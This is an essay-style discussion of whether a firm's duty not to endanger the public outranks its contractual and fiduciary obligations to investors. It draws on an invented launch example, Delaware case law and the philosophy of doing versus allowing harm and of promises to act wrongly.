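# Priority rules between duties not to endanger the public and obligations to investors

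## The conflict and what a priority rule decides

A company that takes investors' money takes on obligations to them. Like everyone else, it also has a duty not to expose other people to a serious risk of harm without adequate justification. A firm can usually meet both, but sometimes the act that would fulfil its obligations to investors would also endanger the public. A priority rule determines which of two conflicting duties prevails, and under what conditions. Moral philosophers have argued about such rules since Plato, though mostly in cases involving promises and lives and seldom in cases involving shareholders. Corporate law also contains a few priority rules.

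### The launch case

The launch case is an invented numerical example of this conflict. A financing agreement obliges a firm to launch a product now. Launching now carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 of the 10 million outsiders living within its reach. If the firm waits six months, it can cut that chance to 1 in 100,000, but the delay costs its 100,000 investors $500 million, or $5,000 each. For rules that need a money value for a life, the example uses $10 million.

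| | Launch now | Wait six months |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the accident | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 0.1 |
| Each outsider's chance of dying, if the danger falls evenly | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Loss to investors from delay | none | $500 million |

Expected deaths are the chance of the accident multiplied by its toll, so 1/1,000 × 10,000 = 10. The only possible outcomes are no deaths, which has a 999 in 1,000 chance after an immediate launch, and 10,000 deaths at once. The figure for each outsider is the chance of the accident multiplied by that person's chance of being among the dead if it happens (10,000 in 10 million, or 1 in 1,000). The launch looks quite different depending on which row of the table one reads, and much of the disagreement between priority rules is about which row should count.

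### What the firm owes, and to whom

A financing agreement is a legally binding promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) distinguishes promissory duties from the duty not to harm in two ways. People take them on voluntarily, and they owe them only to the person who received the promise. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described that person as having temporary authority over the promisor's will in the matter promised. Investors with a contractual launch date can therefore insist on it, and presumably they can also release the firm from it. David Owens, a more recent writer on promising, thinks people want this authority for its own sake, apart from its use for prediction or coordination. If he is right, missing the launch date may wrong the investors in a way that the $500 million does not reflect.

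A fiduciary duty is the legal and moral duty of someone who manages another's interests to act loyally and carefully for that person. Directors and officers are fiduciaries. According to *Ask a MoFo*, a guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the general rule in Delaware, where a large share of big American companies incorporate, is that a director owes loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. This duty binds the people who run the firm, whereas the contract binds the firm itself. A bank that merely lends to the firm normally has only the contract to rely on.

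A firm also owes its investors the truth. Skadden's *Directors' Fiduciary Duties* (2020), another law firm's summary, lists disclosure among the basic duties, along with good faith and oversight. This duty seldom conflicts with safety. The firm in the launch case can wait six months and tell its investors exactly what the wait costs and why. Being candid about the accident estimate would serve both outsiders and investors, whose money depends on the product.

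Some firms also have obligations to a mission, because they have committed themselves to a public purpose in a public pledge or, like public benefit corporations, in their charters. Such a mission can be a reason to launch or to wait. A mission to cure disease is a reason to launch a vaccine, since a six-month delay would harm sick people, while a mission to develop a technology safely is a reason to wait. The launch case does not specify a mission, so the only stated cost of delay is money.

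The firm also has a duty to the 10 million people who signed nothing. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* classes this kind of duty as a general obligation, which people have simply because they are moral agents, as opposed to the role-related obligations of a lifeguard, a lawyer or a company director. It is also a negative duty, which is a duty not to do harm, rather than a positive duty to provide a benefit or prevent a harm. The same encyclopedia's *Deontological Ethics* illustrates the difference with a baby. Holding its head under water is a killing, while walking past a baby that lies face down in a puddle is a failure to save it. Launching the product falls under the negative duty because the firm's own act creates the danger. The fit is imperfect, since the firm does not intend anybody's death and will probably cause none, and many philosophers treat risking a harm,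 causing it and intending it as separate matters.

The non-endangerment duty also has a gap in its wording. It forbids imposing serious risks "without adequate justification", so whether the firm breaches it by launching depends on whether $500 million of investors' money is an adequate justification. The definition cannot settle this, and a priority rule for endangerment and investment is largely a theory of what "adequate" means.

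### Duties that can lose

A pro tanto duty has real force, but another duty can outweigh it. A final verdict is what the agent ought to do after all such duties have been weighed. The standard example comes from Plato's *Republic*. Cephalus defines justice as telling the truth and paying one's debts, and Socrates replies with the case of a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind and wants it back. Without denying that debts matter, Socrates holds that protecting people from harm matters more here. The debtor has a pro tanto duty to return the weapon, but the final verdict is that he should keep it for the time being.

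W. D. Ross, whose *The Right and the Good* (1930) gave this picture its modern form, called such duties "prima facie" duties. Distinguishing them from final verdicts avoids a contradiction. Suppose that "the firm ought to launch now" and "the firm ought to wait" were both final verdicts. The firm cannot do both. Most systems of deontic logic (the logic of obligation) accept that an agent who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that an agent who ought to do something is able to do it. It follows that the firm ought to launch and wait, and therefore can, which contradicts the set-up. Philosophers who believe in genuine moral dilemmas, where neither requirement gives way and the agent does wrong whatever she does, have to give up a principle used in this argument. Ross's view does not require this, because two pro tanto duties can conflict without contradiction, and only one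 of them has to become the final verdict.

A requirement does not disappear when another overrides it. According to the Encyclopedia.com article *Moral Dilemmas*, an overridden requirement can still justify an apology or compensation, just as a weaker physical force still acts on an object when a stronger one prevails.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes conflicts in which the agent does not know which requirement prevails from conflicts in which neither prevails, which are genuine dilemmas. Everyone accepts that the first kind exists, but whether the second does is disputed. A board that cannot tell which duty is stronger may be facing only the first kind, so its case does not prove that genuine dilemmas exist.

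### Real conflicts and apparent ones

In Delaware, fiduciary duty to shareholders alone almost never leaves a manager no choice but to go ahead with a launch.

The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that, under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess a decision that directors make in good faith and with due care, as long as a majority of them have no conflicting interest in it. This holds even if the decision turns out to be unwise. Courts typically intervene over a lack of care only when it amounts to gross negligence. A disinterested board that studies the accident estimate, takes expert advice and votes for the six-month wait has little to fear from a stockholder's lawsuit.

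A director also breaches the duty of loyalty by causing a Delaware corporation to break the law for profit. The members of the American Law Institute, whose restatements of American law carry weight with judges, approved a similar formula in 2022. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2022), which criticizes the formula as confusing and flawed, quotes it as saying that a corporation's objective is to enhance its economic value "within the boundaries of the law" and, in common-law jurisdictions, for the benefit of its shareholders. So if a safety statute forbade the launch, loyalty to investors would forbid it too, and the two duties would not conflict.

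Some safety duties are part of fiduciary duty. In 2015 the ice cream maker Blue Bell had a listeria outbreak. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products, stopped production at all its plants and laid off over a third of its workforce, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. A stockholder sued the directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because the complaint supported an inference that the board had set up no system to monitor food safety. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports that nominal compliance with the regulations was not enough. But the court was ruling on the plaintiff's allegations, before any trial, and the duty is one of oversight, which directors owe to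 the company and its investors, not to consumers.

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta stockholder argued in the Delaware Court of Chancery that most investors hold diversified portfolios, so directors who serve them must avoid activities that harm the economy as a whole. The court rejected the argument because directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one corporation, according to a summary by the law firm Morris James (2024). Fiduciary law therefore does not compel a board to avoid harming outsiders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that a board may still choose to avoid externalities, the costs that a firm's activity puts on people outside it, even where profit would suffer. Stockholders can check that choice through their votes. The commentary also argues that the court went too far in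 insisting on a single-firm focus. The state's own summary is worded more guardedly, and describes wide discretion over how a corporation should seek profit.

In many cases that difference matters little, because safety is profitable. Blue Bell's investors would have been better off with clean plants. But in the launch case, waiting lowers the chance of the accident by 0.00099, so the accident would have to cost investors about $505 billion, or some $5 million each, for the wait to pay for itself in their expected returns. Few investors have that much to lose in one company, and limited liability ordinarily caps a shareholder's loss at what she put in. The investors' financial interests therefore conflict with the public's safety. A court applying the business judgment rule would still be unlikely to redo this calculation, and a board could defend the wait on long-term grounds.

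A priority rule then still has to settle two things. The first is the contract, since the business judgment rule protects directors from suits over their decisions but does not release the firm from its agreements. The second is how directors should use their discretion, since the law permits them to wait or to launch but does not determine which they ought to do. In *McRitchie*, Vice Chancellor Laster expected statutes and regulations to deal with externalities and called corporate law the wrong tool for the job. Where no statute covers the hazard, whether to launch is a moral question for the directors.

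The launch case is a real conflict only if several conditions hold. The law must permit the launch. The agreement must have no clause that excuses a delay for safety, and the investors must be unwilling to waive the date even once they know the risk. The firm must have no third option, such as a small trial that would satisfy the contract and expose very few people. Finally, the promise must be binding, and some philosophers and courts would deny that a promise to do wrong is.

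### What a rule has to supply

The candidate rules fall into four families. Under lexical rules, no loss to investors, however large, can outweigh the duty not to endanger the public. Threshold rules let the firm override that duty only when the good at stake passes some level. Balancing rules compare the danger to the public and investors' losses on one scale, usually with extra weight on the danger. Rules based on justification to each person allow a risk only under a principle that nobody affected could reasonably reject, a test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon.

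Any priority rule needs a ranking, and rankings by type of duty are hard to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it implausible that general obligations always outweigh role-related ones, or the reverse. A lawyer's duty of confidence, for example, sometimes outweighs what she would otherwise owe a stranger, but not always. A ranking also doesn't help when the same duty supports both options. If the product were a vaccine, launching it would endanger some people and waiting would leave others in danger, so "safety first" would not settle whether the firm should launch.

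Plato's case is easy because the harm is grave and the debt can wait. Ross pointed out that the harm may be mild and the promise very important. So a usable rule has to state how serious a harm must be before preventing it takes priority, and over which obligations to investors. A launch date, a projected return and a duty not to deceive may not be equally important.

The older literature gives least help with probability. Philosophers built most of their cases around certain outcomes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes uncertain ones as a question that deontologists (those who hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results) have only recently taken up. In one of its examples, you have promised to attend a lunch and want to take a scenic drive first, but traffic slightly raises the chance that you will miss the lunch. You clearly have a duty to keep the appointment,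 but it is unclear how that duty applies to a small chance of missing it. In the launch case both options carry some chance of 10,000 deaths, so a rule must specify how the firm should treat a chance of breaching a duty. It must also specify whether to judge the options ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by what actually happens to people. A launch that gives each outsider a one-in-a-million chance of death ex ante may leave 10,000 people dead ex post.

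Finally, a rule should settle what the firm still owes to the side that loses, which philosophers call moral residue. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a fairly trivial promise to help a person in need should still make it up to the promisee in some way. By the same reasoning, a firm that waits may owe its investors an explanation, and perhaps compensation. It is harder to state what a firm that launches owes the public it exposes to risk, before or after any accident. Lisa Tessman distinguishes requirements whose breach some other good can make up for from requirements whose breach nothing can make up for. An investor's $5,000 seems to be a loss of the first kind, at least if the investor can do without it for a while, but if an accident kills someone, compensation can go only to the family.

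## Why not endangering people might outrank paying investors

Most people think it is harder to justify injuring someone than leaving that person without a benefit. If they are right, a firm that must either endanger outsiders or disappoint its investors has a reason to put the outsiders first, and that reason does not depend on weighing deaths against money. Philosophers call the underlying claim the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it.

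### From the tram to a person's own body

Philippa Foot compares two cases in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). In the first, a judge can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the second, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a track where five men are working to a track where one man is. In both cases, acting would kill one person and save five, yet most people think that the driver should steer and the judge should refuse. Foot explains that the driver has a duty not to injure the five and a duty not to injure the one, and since he cannot keep both, he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure one person to aid others, and Foot holds that the duty not to injure is generally stronger than the duty to aid.

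A rival explanation is that the judge aims at a death while the driver only foresees one. Foot tested it with a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of another patient who cannot be moved. Making the gas seems wrong even though nobody aims at his death. This matters for companies, which hardly ever intend the deaths their products cause. Foot also mentions merchants who sold cooking oil that they knew to be poisonous. They wanted only to earn a living, but in her view that cannot justify killing innocent people, whether the seller intends the deaths or merely foresees them.

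Foot identified the asymmetry but said little about why it holds. Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended it as a matter of rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out his main argument. Suppose other people could rightly kill a man stuck on the road whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose. He would be safe only when his loss would be at least as great as their gain, and his own wishes would make no difference. His body would in effect belong to the community. For his body to be his own, his say over what happens to it must be able to prevail over the greater needs of others.

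Frances Kamm thinks people have a stronger claim, relative to an agent, to what they have without that agent's current efforts. Someone an agent lets die loses only the life he would have had with the agent's help, and saving him would have meant interfering with the agent.

Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn had not shown why people's protection should follow the distinction between doing and allowing harm, since special rights over the upper half of the body would also give people some say. In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) tries to supply the missing explanation. She imagines that a snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital. In one case, a boulder blocks his road, and if he pushes it aside it will roll down and kill Victor. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but he would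 then reach the hospital too late. Pushing the boulder starts a sequence of events that runs from Bob's act to Victor's body, which Woollard calls causal imposition. A duty to block the boulder would require Bob to use his car and body for Victor's sake, which she calls normative imposition. She argues that nothing really belongs to a person unless he has at least some protection against both. On her view, Bob may therefore let Victor die to save himself, but may not kill him to do so.

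### The argument applied to the launch

In the launch case, the firm would start a sequence of events that could physically harm outsiders, who do not depend on the firm for their lives. The investors' return would exist only through the firm's efforts, so by waiting, the firm would fail to provide them with a benefit. Launching now therefore needs a stronger justification than waiting. The firm is more like Foot's judge than her tram driver, because it would endanger some people to benefit others. Some danger would remain even if the firm waited, so the argument applies only to the extra danger of launching early.

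The same reasoning may apply to a product already on the market. Quinn imagines a passenger who could stop a train before it crushes someone on the track, but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn counts this as killing, even though the passenger does nothing, because the train acts as his agent. A firm that learns of a hazard and leaves its product running for the revenue looks much like the passenger.

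### Whether investors only miss a benefit

An investor with a contract can object that the firm owes her the launch, which someone who merely hoped for a gift cannot. If breaking the contract counts as an injury, the firm has two conflicting duties not to injure, like the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose whom to hit, and it should do the lesser injury. Members of the public would then have priority only if they stood to lose more than the investor.

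Foot argues that a duty to provide something, however strict, need not carry as much weight as a duty not to injure. Parents have a very strict duty to feed their starving children, for example, but they may not commit murder to get the food. Foot accepts that strict duties of aid differ from charity, and a contract presumably gives investors a much stronger claim on the firm than people to whom it owes nothing. It does not follow that the firm may endanger strangers to fulfil that contract.

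This reply works better for investors' returns than for their capital. Foot lists robbing alongside killing as something negative duties forbid, and the capital was the investors' own before the firm had it. Woollard, discussing belongings, borrows a case from Jeff McMahan in which your accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away 10% of your income to save lives in a poor village, and you tell him not to. Because the money is yours, you merely allow the villagers to die. If it had been theirs, taking it away would have been doing them harm. By this test, a firm that raided an account it held for its investors would be doing them harm, whereas a firm that waits six months is declining to use its staff and equipment to earn them a return at once. Something can also belong to you in Woollard's sense without your legally owning it, as a rented car belongs to the driver during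 the rental. Capital that investors have handed over for the firm's use plausibly belongs to the firm in the same way until repayment falls due.

Investors may still object that they are each $5,000 worse off, and that "failing to benefit" is a polite term for a loss. Psychological research gives this objection some support. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When one plan was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble. When another group was told that 400 people would die under the same plan, only 22% preferred it. People mind a loss more than a missed gain, and the wording can change which one they see.

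Kamm replies with a case where everyone faces a loss. A driver is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before a plague of snakes reaches the town, and a sixth healthy person is blocking the road. The five will lose their lives if the driver stops, but it still seems wrong to run over the sixth. So even if the investors' $5,000 fully counts as a loss, that alone would not entitle the firm to kill someone to prevent it.

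### When other people misuse the product

The launch case involves an accident. Suppose instead that the 1 in 1,000 chance is that a customer will use the product to kill 10,000 people. The firm might then be enabling harm rather than doing it. Woollard notes that people do not usually say an agent does a harm when the sequence leading to it runs wholly through someone else's independent will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology describes a man who drives terrorists to a place where they can kill a policeman. His family will die if he refuses. Some deontologists think it may be permissible for him to drive them, but not to kill the policeman himself, even to save his family.

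Foot treated enabling a harm, meaning removing an obstacle to it, as one way of allowing it. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat enabling as a separate category. They think an agent should give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. On their view, a firm whose customers may turn its product on others has a weaker duty than a firm whose product may explode, but a stronger one than a bystander. The terrorists' driver also has his family's lives at stake, which is a far better reason than a late return on an investment.

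Harm that results from a customer's own actions is also not always due to misuse. The people who bought the merchants' oil cooked with it themselves, but they were using it as oil and did not know it was poisonous.

Machines that act without a human operator, such as self-driving cars, are harder to fit into these categories. Kamm argues that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a human can, so reasons for the doctrine that rest on the victim's status also apply to machines. In later work, Woollard argues that how the distinction applies to designers and users depends partly on norms and conventions that people have yet to establish.

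### Risks that come to nothing

The directors have to decide on the early launch before they know the outcome, so a duty that depends on the outcome gives them little guidance. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the launch kills nobody. The firm would then arguably have harmed nobody, and the doctrine of doing and allowing would not apply. Many writers on risk have therefore looked for something wrong in exposing people to risk, whether or not anyone is harmed.

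One proposal is that people have a right not to be put at risk. But nearly everything people do puts someone at some risk, so an unqualified right would forbid ordinary life. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, defends a right against exposure to risks of relevant harm, but considers it alongside the rights of the people whose activities create the risks. According to *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, defenders of the right can either say that only risks above some threshold violate it, or accept that the right is not absolute and require compensation whenever someone infringes it. Both responses have serious practical problems, and without a good account of the threshold, the objection that the right forbids too much looks fatal.

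The launch case shows how little a duty to compensate might achieve. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth $10, so the firm could compensate all 10 million outsiders for $100 million, a fifth of what the delay would cost its investors. If the right required only compensation, the firm could pay that sum and launch without delay.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that endangering people wrongs them by reducing their autonomy. Someone who hides traps in a field takes away the safe ways across it, even if the next walker misses every trap. Similarly, the firm would take away 10 million people's option of living where they do without this danger. Oberdiek's view explains how a risk can wrong someone it never injures, but it may not explain much in this case, because a one-in-a-million chance makes each person only very slightly less safe.

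Another approach depends on whether the harm can be repaired. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* contains a principle against imposing a risk of reparable harm greater than anyone could realistically repair. Since nobody can repair a death, this approach favours outsiders without putting a price on their lives.

Mogensen and MacAskill raise a further problem in *The paralysis argument* (2019). Everyday acts have long-run effects that nobody can foresee, including harmful ones. If doing harm is especially hard to justify, they argue, people should try to do as little as possible with their lives. The unforeseen benefits may be just as large, but *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) reports that Mogensen and MacAskill hold that these don't solve the problem because doing good has no matching special significance.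 They would rather accept a very demanding duty to benefit people in the long term. Charlotte Unruh's answer depends on whether an act raises anyone's ex ante risk of harm. A trip to the shops may lead to somebody's death in two centuries without raising any particular person's risk today, but launching early raises the risk to each outsider a hundredfold. If the doctrine covers acts that raise people's risk in advance, it covers the launch whether or not the accident happens.

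### Attacks on the distinction itself

All of this assumes that the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters. James Rachels tried to show in 1975 that it does not. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own young cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels argued that if Smith behaves no worse than Jones, killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

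Scott Hill replies that the two men had different options, because Smith could not have merely let his cousin die. He imagines a third agent who finds the boy drowning and kills him anyway, and thinks this agent behaves worse than either man. Kamm thinks that if a death were needed to bring the boy back, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Not everyone will share these reactions, but Quinn's reply does not depend on them. The doctrine concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and two unjustified acts can be equally bad even if one would have been easier to justify. For example, the police need less reason than other citizens to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad. Smith and Jones have no justification at all, so comparing them cannot show which act needs more justification. By the same reasoning, a firm that cheats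 its investors cannot excuse itself by saying that it broke only the weaker duty.

Shelly Kagan also rejects Rachels's inference, because a factor can matter in some cases without making a difference in every pair of cases. But he also doubts that anyone can define the distinction between doing and allowing harm in a way that both matches ordinary judgement and matters morally. One possible definition is that an agent does a harm if it would not have happened had the agent never existed. Kagan imagines a king whose younger brother has squandered his inheritance. The king refuses him food, and he starves. Had the king never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, so by this definition the king did the harm, even though he plainly let his brother die and did not kill him.

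Jonathan Bennett's definition says that an agent does harm, rather than allowing it, if most of the ways the agent could have behaved would not have led to that harm. The distinction then has no moral weight of its own, and killing seems worse than letting die only because it is usually easier to avoid. That would not help the outsiders much in the launch case, where avoiding the extra danger costs $500 million. Howard-Snyder answers Bennett with an assassin who shoots a man whom a second assassin would otherwise have shot. Since the man would still have died in most of the ways the first assassin could have behaved, Bennett's definition implies that the first assassin merely allowed the death. Woollard's account, which traces the sequence from act to victim, partly responds to such problems. A review of her later book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, contends that her account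 still misses some clear cases of doing harm.

Another objection is based on the victim's interests. A person facing death has every reason to care about losing his life, his family and his future. He seems to have little reason to care whether someone causes the avalanche that buries him or merely fails to stop it, and he would give up nothing he values to choose between the two. Yet the doctrine can require another person to die because of that difference. Quinn and Woollard could reply that the victim has an interest in authority over his own body, apart from his interest in surviving. The critic will answer that people care about this authority only if they already think that killing violates it and letting die does not, which is the point in dispute.

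The reply does not fully answer the charge of circularity. Practical defences of the distinction avoid the charge by arguing that a society may need people to take special responsibility for what they do, whatever a particular victim has reason to prefer. Samuel Scheffler makes the related argument that people cannot hold one another to moral requirements without some such distinction. Even if every defence failed, the firm would still have a reason to wait, because the outsiders could lose their lives and the investors $5,000 each. But it would have to weigh how bad death is against how small the risk is and how many investors there are.

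### Two meanings of "more stringent"

Investors could not settle the matter by arguing that the firm's duty to them is stricter because people must go to great lengths to keep their contracts. Kamm's work on supererogation (good acts that go beyond duty) shows why. In *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, Muñoz retells a case that Kamm first discussed in 1985. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you pass a collapsing building where you could save a life by making a great sacrifice. You may decline to make the rescue. You may also break your promise in order to make it, but you may not sit there and neither save the life nor keep the promise. An act you have no duty to perform can therefore override one you would otherwise have to perform.

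One duty can be "more stringent" than another because it requires a greater sacrifice or because it is harder to override, and a duty can be more stringent in one sense but not the other. A firm may have to empty its reserves and sell its buildings to pay its creditors, though it need not spend nearly as much on rescuing strangers, so the debt requires the greater sacrifice. But the firm may surely pay a day late if that is the only way to get people out of a fire, so the debt is easier to override. The amount a firm must give up to honour a contract therefore does not show that the contract takes priority over other people's safety.

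The duty not to kill is strict in two senses. It can require people to give up their own lives, so Bob must die rather than push the boulder onto Victor. It also holds when killing one person would save more, so the judge may not execute one innocent man to save five. The duty not to impose a small risk is much less demanding, since nobody is required to die to spare a stranger a one-in-a-million chance of death.

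The asymmetry therefore gives the firm a presumption against launching early, which a strong enough reason might rebut. Foot denied having shown that nobody may ever injure one person to aid others, and Woollard calls the constraint on doing harm significant but not absolute. On Woollard's account, people may speak without worrying about the tiny vibrations they cause in other people's eardrums, but Bob must not push the boulder. A one-in-a-million chance of death lies somewhere between these cases, and neither Foot nor Woollard says how much money would justify imposing it.

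## Whether a promise or contract to act wrongly binds

The firm in the launch case has promised its investors that it will launch now. If an early launch would wrong the public, perhaps that promise never bound the firm, or stopped binding it once the danger became known. The investors would then have no promissory claim to weigh against public safety, and nobody would need a rule for ranking the two. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such promises bind, and courts have developed their own answer for contracts.

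### The getaway driver

Suppose a driver promises some bank robbers that she will drive the getaway car, then stays at home on the day of the robbery. Almost everyone agrees that she should stay at home, but they disagree about whether she breaks an obligation to the robbers by doing so.

On one view, the driver's promise to take part in the bank robbery never bound her. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, gives the usual reason. Her duty not to take part in a robbery existed before the promise and takes priority over it, and if promises could cancel such duties, anyone could escape a duty by promising somebody to violate it. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius reached the same conclusion by comparing a promise to a transfer of property. A promisor hands over part of her liberty to decide what she will do, but nobody is at liberty to rob a bank, so the driver had nothing to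 hand over. Seana Shiffrin, in *Immoral, Conflicting, and Redundant Promises* (2011), and Gary Watson have recently defended the claim that such promises are void.

Zhang (2015), in *Promissory Obligation and Its Structure of Justification*, supports that claim with a harsher case, in which Aiden promises Bella that he will murder her neighbour. If the promise created even a weak obligation, Aiden would have some moral reason to kill the neighbour, Bella would have some right to demand it, and it would be fitting for Aiden to regret that he could not go through with it. Zhang finds all three implausible.

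Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, defends the opposite view, that a promise can bind someone who is fully justified in breaking it. He thinks an obligation has three marks: it makes sense to do the act simply because one promised, it makes sense to disregard certain considerations, such as one's own convenience, and guilt is fitting if one doesn't do it. He thinks all three may be present in the driver's case. A decent person would care far more about the robbery than about letting the robbers down, but Owens doubts that anyone would admire a driver who was wholly indifferent to having given her word.

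Owens's best argument concerns a driver who is about to back out of a robbery because she is afraid. The robbers notice her cowardice and release her from her promise before the raid. Owens argues that she should be relieved, because she no longer has to do something she would feel guilty about. But if the promise was void, backing out would have wronged nobody, and the release changed nothing. Shiffrin holds that people who make such promises commit a different wrong by misrepresenting themselves as able to take on the obligation. Owens replies that the driver had already done that before the robbers released her, so it cannot explain why the release improved her position. The argument persuades only readers who think her relief makes sense. Others can say that she is confused, as people often are when they feel guilty about harmless things.

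Two other writers separate whether a promise exists from whether it is right to make or keep it. Margaret Gilbert treats a promise as a joint commitment by promisor and promisee to a plan that one of them will carry out. According to Owens, she accepts that promises to do wrong are valid and leaves open whether anyone ought to keep them. In *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, Liberman distinguishes what makes an act a promise from what makes it permissible to promise. For Liberman, the driver did make a promise, but it was wrong to make, partly because people tend to do what they have promised, so she made it likelier that she would help with a robbery.

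A third position ties the force of a promise to its purpose. In *The Point of Promises*, Riedener and Schwind argue that someone who promises an act also communicates, explicitly or implicitly, a reason to do it for the other person's sake. They call this reason the point of the promise. The promise strengthens this existing reason and protects it against some competing considerations, rather than creating a new one. In their example, Uma promises to kill a rival applicant so that her friend Theo will get a job. Her duty not to kill rules out Theo's job as a reason for killing, so the promise has no reason to strengthen and does not oblige her to kill. But helping Theo find work is a good reason to proofread his application, and her promise may oblige her to do that instead.

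What the driver owes the robbers depends on what she and they understood the promise to be for. If its only purpose was to help them get away with the robbery, she owes them nothing, because every act that would serve that purpose is wrong. If she agreed to drive because one of them needed money for an operation, she may have to help him get the money honestly.

### What someone owes after breaking such a promise

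If the promise was void, the driver has not wronged the robbers by staying at home and owes them no apology for it. She might owe them an apology for misleading them, and she would presumably have to return any money they had paid her in advance. But these duties would arise from the deception and the payment rather than from the promise.

Owens thinks that a justified breach still wrongs the promisee. Suppose you have promised a scarce drug to one group of patients and then learn that it would save more people in another group. Even if you should give it to the larger group, you have let the first group down in a way you would not have if a flood had destroyed the drug. They should not blame you, because you had a justification, but it makes sense for you to ask their forgiveness. You may also owe them compensation.

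Riedener and Schwind hold that the main remaining duty is to do the next best thing. They contrast a wife who has ruined her marriage through a long affair with a father who promised his children to give up smoking and then had a few cigarettes at a party. The wife can now offer only an apology, and perhaps some reparation, because the relationship that gave her promise its point is gone. The father has to stop smoking from now on, because his lungs are still worth protecting.

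### Named acts, open means and targets

Few agreements with investors are as plainly wrong as a plan to rob a bank. An agreement may explicitly require a dangerous act, such as selling a heater without its safety cut-off when both sides know what the cut-off is for. Directors may instead owe their investors a general duty to seek returns that doesn't specify how. Or a firm may promise to meet a target, such as shipping 10,000 heaters by June, and discover in May that it can do so only by skipping the tests that catch a lethal fault.

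The promise to sell heaters without the cut-off seems void, because the investors knew what they were asking for, much as the robbers did. Zhang bases promissory obligation on the expectations that promisors create. On this view, a promise gives assurance because it shows that the promisor takes moral reasons seriously. Someone who promises to commit a murder shows the opposite, so the other party has no good grounds to rely on the promise. Investors who knowingly finance a lethal product are in much the same position.

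A general duty to seek returns usually contains no promise to act wrongly that could be declared void, because it does not require any particular act. A director who turns down a dangerous way to make money has not broken the duty, though she may have to look harder for a safe way. If she finds none, her investors may be disappointed, but she was only obliged to seek returns, not to guarantee them.

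The June target is a much harder case for the view that such promises are void. Judith Jarvis Thomson discusses someone who promises to lend a book and then learns that it belongs to a third person, so that the only way to keep the promise is to steal it. She thinks this promise still binds because the borrower was not at fault in accepting it, whereas a promise to join a terrorist plot does not bind because the person who accepted it was at fault. Investors who accepted an innocent-looking shipping target are like the borrower. If discovering the defect made the promise void, these blameless investors would lose their claim, and a firm could be released from its promise by its own careless design.

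Owens doubts that a promise is invalid just because the promisee knows that keeping it would wrong someone. Suppose C has promised to lend a book to B, and A, who needs it more, persuades C to promise it to him instead. A knows that C can keep this new promise only by wronging B, yet it seems valid, since resolving the conflict is C's responsibility. An investor might similarly say that safe production is the firm's responsibility. The comparison is much less convincing when the people wronged could be killed, and Owens allows that some acts may be so abhorrent that there is no value in being able to bind someone to do them.

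He also argues that nobody has clearly defined which promises are supposed to be void. Emptying a bank vault is not wrong in itself, since security firms do it every day, and the robbers would be glad if the money were free to take. They wanted the driver's help in getting the money, and robbery was only the means. Similarly, investors want heaters sold and would be glad if nobody got hurt. A firm could describe nearly any dangerous undertaking in this way, without mentioning the danger.

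Riedener and Schwind handle the June target better because they treat promises to do something wicked and promises that merely conflict with earlier duties in the same way. If skipping the tests would be wrong, the firm has no obligation to skip them. But the point of the target was to earn the investors a return, and that still gives the firm reason to do other things. The firm might ship the 6,000 heaters it can test by June and send the rest as soon as they pass. However, an investor who wanted the June date for its own sake would get less than she was promised, and an account like Owens's better explains why she has a complaint.

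### How courts treat such contracts

Sidgwick compared immoral promises to contracts for acts that a person is not legally free to do, which he described as invalid. Modern courts often weigh several considerations before they refuse to enforce a contract. Whether to enforce it is a narrower question than whether the parties had a moral obligation.

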